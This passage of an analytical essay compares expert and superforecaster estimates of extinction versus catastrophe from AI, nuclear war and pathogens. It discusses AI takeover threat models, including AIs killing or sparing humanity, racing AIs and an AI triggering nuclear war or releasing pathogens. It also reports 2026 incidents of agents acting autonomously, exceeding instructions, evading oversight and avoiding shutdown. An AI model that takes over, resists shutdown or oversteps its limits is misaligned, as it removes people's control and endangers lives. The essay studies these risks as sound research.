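The 25% is the chance of extinction given any takeover, but the formula above uses the chance given a takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Greenblatt does not estimate how many takeovers would kill that many, but his other figures imply a minimum. He expects some people to survive in 75% of takeovers, with an average of 35% of humanity dying in those. For the average to be that high, at least 28% of the takeovers with survivors must kill a tenth or more. Including the takeovers that end in extinction, at least 46% of all takeovers must kill that many. His estimates therefore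 imply that r(takeover) is between 25% and about 55%, ignoring differences in timing.

Greenblatt's definitions still differ from the tournament's in several ways. He counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, many of which would come after 2100, and he counts people as dead if an AI has altered them drastically without their consent. Both choices make his figure higher than it would be under the tournament's definitions. But he counts humanity as surviving if an AI keeps 1,000 people in a shelter, which would be extinction under the tournament's definitions. This difference could matter a lot, because an AI with only a slight interest in people might keep very few of them.

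The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares on *But why would the AI kill us?*, also separates takeover from mass death. He thinks there is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. If we combine this with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction, half of the takeovers that kill billions would kill everyone, as in the invented example above. The two numbers come from different people, so this is only a rough check that the example is reasonable.

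A reader of Greenblatt's notes used the same reasoning but reached a very different estimate, giving at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little, including about 1% for preferences it acquired in training. The reader argued that developers would have to solve most of the problem of controlling an AI's goals to make it care about real people, and that if they had done so, there would probably have been no takeover. An AI that had learned a distorted version of the goal might prefer simulated people who constantly praised it. Since Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all, the reader's estimate implies extinction in at least about 85% of takeovers.

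Much of the gap between 25% and 85% therefore comes from uncertainty about whether an AI that disobeys people would still come out of training with some slight concern for them. The reader is right that we should not expect it to have exactly the concern we want, but sparing people requires much less than that, and AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so 1% seems too low. 85% is also hard to defend with any confidence, because nobody has observed the goals of an AI capable of taking over. Any value of r(takeover) from 25% to 90% seems reasonable.

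### What sceptics and worriers disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg and colleagues report in full, gives some evidence about what AI risk sceptics and people worried about AI believe. Eleven people from each group debated the risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

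Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They also forecast existential catastrophe from AI, defined as extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and productive would not count. Unlike Ord's definition, this one nearly always requires mass death, so we can reasonably divide the second forecast by the first.

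| Group | AI kills over 60% | Existential catastrophe from AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 32% | 20% | 63% |
| Sceptics | 1% | 0.12% | 12% |

The ratios are calculated from the groups' medians. They would be somewhat lower if the first question had asked about the death of 10% of humanity instead of 60%. The sceptics' ratio of 12% is close to the 17.8% from the tournament, while the worried group's 63% is far above the AI specialists' 25%.

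The worried group's forecast of existential catastrophe was 167 times the sceptics'. We can split this into a factor of 32 for mass death and a factor of about 5 for what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive. The organisers chose sceptics who had given extinction from AI a chance below 1% and looked for worried participants who would give existential catastrophe more than 10%. Choosing people by the numerator tends to push their ratios apart, so the factor of 5 may exaggerate how much such people usually differ.

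In a separate survey, participants divided the risk of extinction by cause.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Deliberate human misuse makes up about 3% of the worried group's total and half of the sceptics'. The worried group's estimate for intentional extinction by AI was 600 times the sceptics', but its estimate for misuse was only 17 times theirs. The two groups' estimates of the chance that misuse would cause a catastrophe short of extinction were within a factor of ten of each other. They therefore disagreed mainly about AI that acts on its own, which is the kind the argument from agency applies to.

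The two groups disagreed about when such AI would take over as well as what it would do. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). But when asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

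The sceptics' low forecasts for 2100 may therefore be weak evidence of how they think a takeover would end. Someone who expects no takeover for four centuries can give a tiny chance of extinction by 2100 while believing that most takeovers would kill everyone. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, gave a 15% chance that a very advanced AI would seek human extinction, and thought some fellow sceptics would find that high. To get the chance that such an AI would cause extinction, Gus's figure would need to be multiplied by the AI's chance of success.

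The groups also reasoned from different precedents. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps. The animal comparison only partly supports a high ratio, because many species have survived alongside humans, including some that people try hard to get rid of. One worried participant lowered their forecast during the project after learning more about how often humans had driven other species extinct.

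Another disagreement was about what would happen if there were many powerful AIs instead of one. A participant suggested that AIs with different interests might uphold existing laws and institutions, and stop any one of them from seizing military computers. But according to Greenblatt's notes, if several AIs were racing to expand, each might kill people it would have preferred to spare, because sparing them would take time and let the others get ahead. Having many powerful AIs could therefore make a takeover less likely, but make extinction more likely if a takeover happened anyway.

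### What the 2026 incidents add

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that by September 2026 some AI agents had acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resembled the rogue AI people fear. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which said that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

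Participants in the 2023 collaboration had already said how they would respond to stronger evidence of this kind. The question whose answer would most narrow the disagreement between sceptical and worried participants was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. An agent that exceeds its instructions would meet at most part of this test.

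If the test were met, the median sceptic would put existential catastrophe from AI at 1%, ten times as high as if it were not. The sceptics' original forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity was also 1%, so that forecast would have to rise too, unless they thought humanity would not recover from such an event. They would presumably be reacting to evidence that people could lose control of AI. Some worried participants would have become less worried, because the finding would show that testers could detect dangerous abilities in time.

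Evidence about control can still affect the overall ratio through the formula. If the incidents persuaded someone that takeovers make up half of AI catastrophes instead of a third, the ratio in the invented example would rise from 18% to 26%, even with the chance that a takeover catastrophe kills everyone unchanged at 50%. An agent that breaks into a computer system it was supposed to leave alone has escaped some of its developers' control, but we learn almost nothing from this about whether an AI with complete power would spare anyone.

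Other evidence would be more useful for that purpose. Researchers could test whether AI systems that disobey their instructions still avoid harming people when this slightly hinders the systems' own goals. They could also measure how long power stations, mines and chip factories would keep running without human workers, since an AI that depended on people for its electricity would have a strong reason not to kill them all.

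## When the ratio decides which danger ranks first

By the superforecasters' median estimates, nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is more likely to cause extinction. The extinction ranking depends on each danger's extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, so we can calculate how wrong those ratios would have to be for nuclear war to rank first.

### Break-even ratios

A danger's probability of extinction is its probability of catastrophe, C, multiplied by its ratio, r. AI is therefore more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction if

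C(AI) × r(AI) > C(nuclear) × r(nuclear).

For the superforecasters, the left side is 0.38% and the right side is 0.074%. If we lower only AI's ratio, the two sides become equal at

r(AI) = 0.074% / 2.13% = 3.5%.

If we raise only the nuclear ratio, the two extinction probabilities match at 0.38% / 4% = 9.5%. Either ratio would have to be wrong by a factor of about five to make them equal. The table gives the same calculation for the specialists and for engineered pathogens, using the published medians for 2100.

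| Forecasters | Rival to AI | AI's ratio | AI falls behind below | Rival's ratio | Rival moves ahead above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 17.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 17.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% |
| Specialists | Nuclear war | 25% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 37.5% |
| Specialists | Engineered pathogens | 25% | 8.3% | 33% | 100% |

The specialists rank AI first for both catastrophe and extinction, so AI doesn't need a higher ratio to lead. If AI and nuclear war had the same ratio, AI would still be one and a half times as likely to cause extinction. Engineered pathogens have the second-highest median for extinction, but even if every engineered-pathogen catastrophe killed nearly everyone, their extinction probability would only equal AI's.

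A factor of five is small compared with some of the possible errors in these forecasts. The public's median for extinction from AI, for example, fell 600,000-fold when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages. But an error can change the ranking only if it affects the two dangers differently. If the superforecasters exaggerated both ratios a hundredfold, the order would stay the same. AI leads as long as its ratio is more than 1.9 times the nuclear one (4% divided by 2.13%), and on the medians it is 9.6 times as high.

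For the same reason, we should correct both ratios or neither. If the superforecasters had in mind the death of 99.9% of humanity, the earlier correction lowers AI's ratio to about 2.7%, below the 3.5% in the table. But it lowers the nuclear ratio much further, to about 0.02%, so AI would be dozens of times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

AI usually stays ahead with other groups' ratios too. The 16 superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores had an AI ratio of 4.8%. Their forecast of an AI catastrophe was slightly lower than the whole group's, so AI needs a ratio of 4.1% to match the whole group's forecast of extinction from nuclear war, and is only just ahead. Applying the nuclear specialists' ratio of 6.9% to the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe gives a 0.28% chance of extinction, below the 0.38% for AI. The general existential-risk experts' ratio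 of 9.7% gives 0.39%, which would put nuclear war narrowly first, though these experts may also have had a higher ratio for AI. Research on nuclear winter supports AI's lead. If the nuclear ratio is 1% or less, AI needs a ratio of only about 2% to match nuclear war.

AI would stay ahead even if only a small share of AI catastrophes were takeovers. If half of takeover catastrophes kill nearly everyone and 2% of other AI catastrophes do, AI's ratio reaches 3.5% when takeovers make up about 3% of AI catastrophes. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' chances of catastrophe but thinks nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction must believe that takeovers would be very rare, that they would nearly always leave survivors, or that nuclear war is much deadlier than the superforecasters thought.

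We have little reason to prefer either group's ranking, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate on near-term questions. Averaging their medians puts AI first on both catastrophe (7.1%, against 6% for nuclear war) and extinction (1.7% against 0.3%). Geometric means put nuclear war slightly ahead on catastrophe, at 5.7% against 5.1%, but make extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. For someone who trusts the two groups equally, the ratio therefore matters less to the ranking than it does on the superforecasters' figures alone.

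### How much worse extinction is

Someone who agrees that AI is the likelier cause of extinction may still worry more about nuclear war, because catastrophes that people survive are terrible too. Suppose extinction is k times as bad as such a catastrophe. We can score each danger as

P(catastrophe without extinction) + k × P(extinction).

In percentage points, the superforecasters' medians give

AI: 1.75 + 0.38k

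Nuclear war: 3.926 + 0.074k.

The scores are equal when 0.306k = 2.176, so AI overtakes nuclear war at a k of about 7.1.

If we halve AI's ratio to 8.9%, 0.19 points move from extinction to survivable catastrophe. AI's score becomes 1.94 + 0.19k, and AI now overtakes nuclear war only at a k of about 17. The change is large because halving AI's chance of extinction removes more than half of its lead over nuclear war, which shrinks from 0.306 points to 0.116. In general, if E is the probability of extinction, the break-even weight is

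k = 1 + [C(nuclear) − C(AI)] / [E(AI) − E(nuclear)].

As AI's ratio falls towards 3.5%, the denominator approaches zero and k grows without limit. An error in the nuclear ratio usually matters less. If nuclear war could never cause extinction, k would fall only from 7.1 to 5.9. But if the nuclear ratio were the specialists' 6.9%, k would rise to 19.

The same equation gives the AI ratio needed for AI to rank first at each value of k.

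| Extinction is k times as bad | AI ranks first if its ratio exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |

If k is below about 1.9, nuclear war ranks first even if every AI catastrophe ends in extinction. If k is above 100, its exact value hardly matters, because the ranking depends almost entirely on the chances of extinction. The ranking is most sensitive to AI's ratio when k is between about 3 and 20. With the specialists' median estimates, however, AI ranks first at any k.

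If we count only the deaths of people alive at the time, k falls within or close to this sensitive range. Extinction kills about ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, but only twice as many as one that kills half of humanity. A k of 7.1 corresponds to survivable catastrophes that kill 14% of people on average. If the average is higher, nuclear war ranks first on the superforecasters' medians.

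Using one k for both dangers also assumes their survivable catastrophes are equally bad. Suppose survivable nuclear catastrophes kill 40% of humanity on average, about as many as the war that puts 47 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, while survivable AI catastrophes kill 20%. The expected loss by 2100 is then 1.6% of humanity from nuclear war and 0.7% from AI. AI would rank first only if its ratio exceeded 71%. These death tolls are invented, but they show that someone who counts only present lives could reasonably put nuclear war first while thinking AI is five times as likely to cause extinction.

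Someone who also cares about people who would otherwise be born will usually choose a much higher k, because extinction prevents all later births, while a population that loses a fifth of its members can recover. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify attention to AI risk without relying on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. But ranking AI above nuclear war on cost-benefit grounds alone requires more confidence in AI's ratio or in the specialists' higher chance of catastrophe.

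### The ranking at different dates

The superforecasters put nuclear war first on both measures for 2030, so no value of k could put AI ahead. In their forecasts for 2050, AI leads narrowly on extinction.

| Forecast to | AI's ratio | Ratio AI needs to match nuclear war on extinction | AI ranks first if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 10% | No value |
| 2050 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 56 |
| 2100 | 17.8% | 3.5% | 7.1 |

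With a k of 10, nuclear war therefore ranks first for the period to 2050, and AI ranks first for the period to 2100. Someone choosing a project whose effects will all come in the next few years may rank the dangers differently from someone training researchers who will work until 2070, even if they agree on every probability.

The specialists ranked AI above nuclear war sooner. They gave each a 0.02% chance of causing extinction by 2030, though they thought nuclear war was about three times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by then. For 2050, they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause either outcome.

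The superforecasters' ranking for 2030 is the least secure, because they put the chance of extinction from AI at only 1 in a million. A tenfold increase would match their forecast for nuclear war and still be only 1 in 100,000. They have underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to raise the AI forecast.

Superforecasters could also come to see AI as a more likely cause of catastrophe by 2100 than nuclear war if they changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. In the closing survey, they gave it only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. If they became convinced that it would arrive by then, and AI's ratio stayed the same, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would rise to the 5.6% calculated earlier, above the 4% for nuclear war. AI would then rank first at any k above 1.

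### When an AI uses a pathogen or a nuclear weapon

The ranking also depends on how we classify an extinction with more than one cause. For nuclear weapons, the tournament used a "but-for" test, which attributed deaths to the weapons only if the event would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement in the preceding year. Deaths from a nuclear winter could count. A panel of experts would settle disputed cases.

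Under this kind of test, an event can have two causes. If an AI killed nearly everyone by starting a nuclear war, and neither the AI nor the weapons could have done it alone, the extinction would count under both. But if the AI had a pathogen ready in case the missiles failed, the nuclear weapons would be replaceable and the extinction would count only under AI. Similarly, if terrorists would probably have built a weapon without a chatbot's help, their attack would not count under AI.

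When the tournament's teams discussed AI, they included deaths from nuclear weapons and pathogens. Hadshar quotes one rationale in which a military computer virus learns to improve itself, passes a simulated test of starting a nuclear war, and then decides to prove itself by starting a real one. Another team wrote that many forecasters had cited a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, deliberately or by accident.

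It is less clear whether participants counted AI-released pathogens when they forecast biological risk. Williams thinks that if the experts had these in mind, they may have assumed that an AI wouldn't count as a non-state actor, which the tournament defined as an individual, group or organisation. The questions on biological weapons would then exclude such a release, but the general forecast for engineered pathogens could still include it.

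The superforecasters probably counted most extinctions from AI-released pathogens only under AI, and not in their biological forecasts. They gave all pathogens together a 0.012% chance of causing extinction. If that included every AI-caused extinction that depended on a pathogen, those extinctions would make up at most 3% of the 0.38% chance they gave AI. That share seems too low, since the RAND team described in Scientific American expected that AI could spread several deadly pathogens across the world quickly. The superforecasters may instead have disagreed with RAND, but this is less likely.

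Suppose instead that half of AI extinctions involve a pathogen, and that we count those under pathogens rather than AI. AI's probability of extinction falls to 0.19% and that of pathogens rises to 0.202%, so pathogens rank first. On the specialists' medians, moving a third of AI's 3% to pathogens would make the two probabilities equal. On the superforecasters' medians, nuclear war would overtake AI if we moved 40% of AI extinctions to it.

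We should also move the catastrophes, or the extinctions and catastrophes in each ratio will cover different events. If half of AI's catastrophes moved to pathogens along with half of its extinctions, AI's ratio would stay at 17.8%, while the ratio for all pathogens would rise from 0.7% to 7%. Biological catastrophes would then look ten times as likely to end in extinction, even though nobody had changed their estimate for any event.

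For deciding what to prevent, it makes more sense to count such events under both dangers, because removing either cause would prevent them. In the example, preventing every AI extinction would avert the full 0.38%, while a perfect defence against pathogens would avert 0.202%. Pathogens would rank above AI only if about 97% or more of AI extinctions depended on a pathogen. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some extinctions twice. The overlap also means that better defences against disease could do much more to prevent extinction than the superforecasters' 0.012% suggests.

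### Counting existential catastrophes instead

Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, and these differ between dangers. For AI, the main one is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. For nuclear war and pathogens, it is a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Axios notes that people who give their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI, mean different outcomes by it, and some mean literal extinction. Comparing an AI estimate that includes outcomes short of extinction with an extinction forecast for nuclear war exaggerates AI's lead.

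In the superforecasters' median forecasts, extinction from nuclear war is 0.306 percentage points less likely than extinction from AI, and a nuclear catastrophe that humanity survives has a probability of 3.93%. Adding the catastrophes from which humanity never recovers to nuclear war's extinction figure would make it equal to AI's if they were 7.8% of the survivable ones, provided that nothing was added to AI's figure. The table shows how this share rises as we add disempowerment to AI's figure, and gives the same calculation for all pathogens, natural and engineered.

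| Chance of permanent disempowerment added to AI | Unrecovered share needed for nuclear war | Unrecovered share needed for pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.38% | 17% | 42% |
| 1% | 33% | 77% |

The forecasts on recovery suggest a much lower share for nuclear war. On the Metaculus figures given earlier, about 5% of nuclear catastrophes reduce the population by 95%, and 31% of declines that large lead neither to early extinction nor to recovery by 3000. Under 2% of nuclear catastrophes would then go unrecovered, even if we count any recovery after 3000 as no recovery. The true share could be higher, because smaller wars might also do permanent damage, for example by leaving a worldwide dictatorship in power. But it would have to be at least four times as high as this estimate to put nuclear war first.

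Published estimates of existential catastrophe from nuclear war vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute lists one of 0.005% by 2115 from Pamlin and Armstrong, who counted both extinction and a collapse into great suffering without recovery. It also lists an extrapolation by Aird of 1.58% by 2100, more than 300 times as high. If we compared that 1.58% with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, nuclear war would rank first, but only because its figure includes outcomes besides extinction.

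Broad estimates for AI are higher still. Carlsmith's is 5% by 2070 and Ord's is 10% by 2120. Hadshar infers a 5.8% chance by 2070 that loss of control of AGI causes extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, based on figures published by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. All three estimates exceed Aird's nuclear estimate, even though two of them end earlier.

How much to add to AI's extinction forecast depends on what counts as losing humanity's potential. Some people who work on existential risk think permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values still shape the future. Someone who accepts this might add very little, while someone who thinks any permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe might add several percentage points.

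A person's ranking of AI could depend more on which outcomes they include than on how many people they expect AI to kill. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave existential catastrophe from AI a median chance of 0.12% by 2100, but gave 30% to a wider set of severe outcomes over a thousand years. The longer period explains some of the difference.

### What the forecasters would fund

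The tournament's opening and closing surveys also asked participants how they would divide resources among the dangers. Hadshar describes three questions, one each about dividing an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on avoiding catastrophic risks.

Across the two groups and two surveys, AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, in which nuclear risk received the largest share and AI the second largest. It is unsurprising that the experts favoured AI, since it ranked first on both measures in the specialists' medians. The superforecasters' answers are more interesting because they thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

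Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded. On this view, an extra $10,000 would do the most good if spent on AI risk because fewer people were already working on it, even if nuclear risk deserved a larger total budget. The $50 billion question removes this advantage because it describes an imaginary world where nobody is spending anything on either danger.

The questions differed in two other ways that could favour nuclear risk. The $10,000 question mentioned existential risk, while the $50 billion question mentioned catastrophic risk, on which the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. The imaginary world would also lack whatever spending now helps prevent nuclear war, so participants might think it much more likely there than their forecasts implied. Neither difference explains why the superforecasters gave AI the largest share of the $50 billion in the opening survey.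 They may have changed their minds during the tournament, or the people who skipped the closing survey may have been more worried about AI.

If they had divided the $50 billion in proportion to their medians for extinction, AI would have received about $40 billion and nuclear war $8 billion, with the rest going to pathogens and other natural dangers. If they had used their medians for catastrophe instead, AI would have received $13 billion and nuclear war $25 billion.

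Neither division would necessarily do the most good, because a danger's probability doesn't tell us how much an extra dollar would reduce it. Suppose $1 billion could cut either the chance of extinction from nuclear war by a tenth or the chance from AI by a hundredth. Spending it on nuclear war would remove 0.0074 percentage points of extinction risk, about twice the 0.0038 points removed by spending it on AI, even though AI is five times as likely to cause extinction. Hadshar points out that if nothing could reduce AI risk, its size would be irrelevant to spending. She adds that for people choosing a career, their own skills may matter more than any of these forecasts.

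The forecasts also reflect what participants expected governments and companies to do. Participants may have given nuclear war a low probability because they expected governments to keep working to prevent it, so the low number isn't a reason to stop. Williams suggests asking forecasters for their estimates under different policies. If they put extinction from AI at 0.38% without a policy and 0.30% with it, we could compare that reduction of 0.08 percentage points with what the same money would achieve against nuclear war or pathogens.
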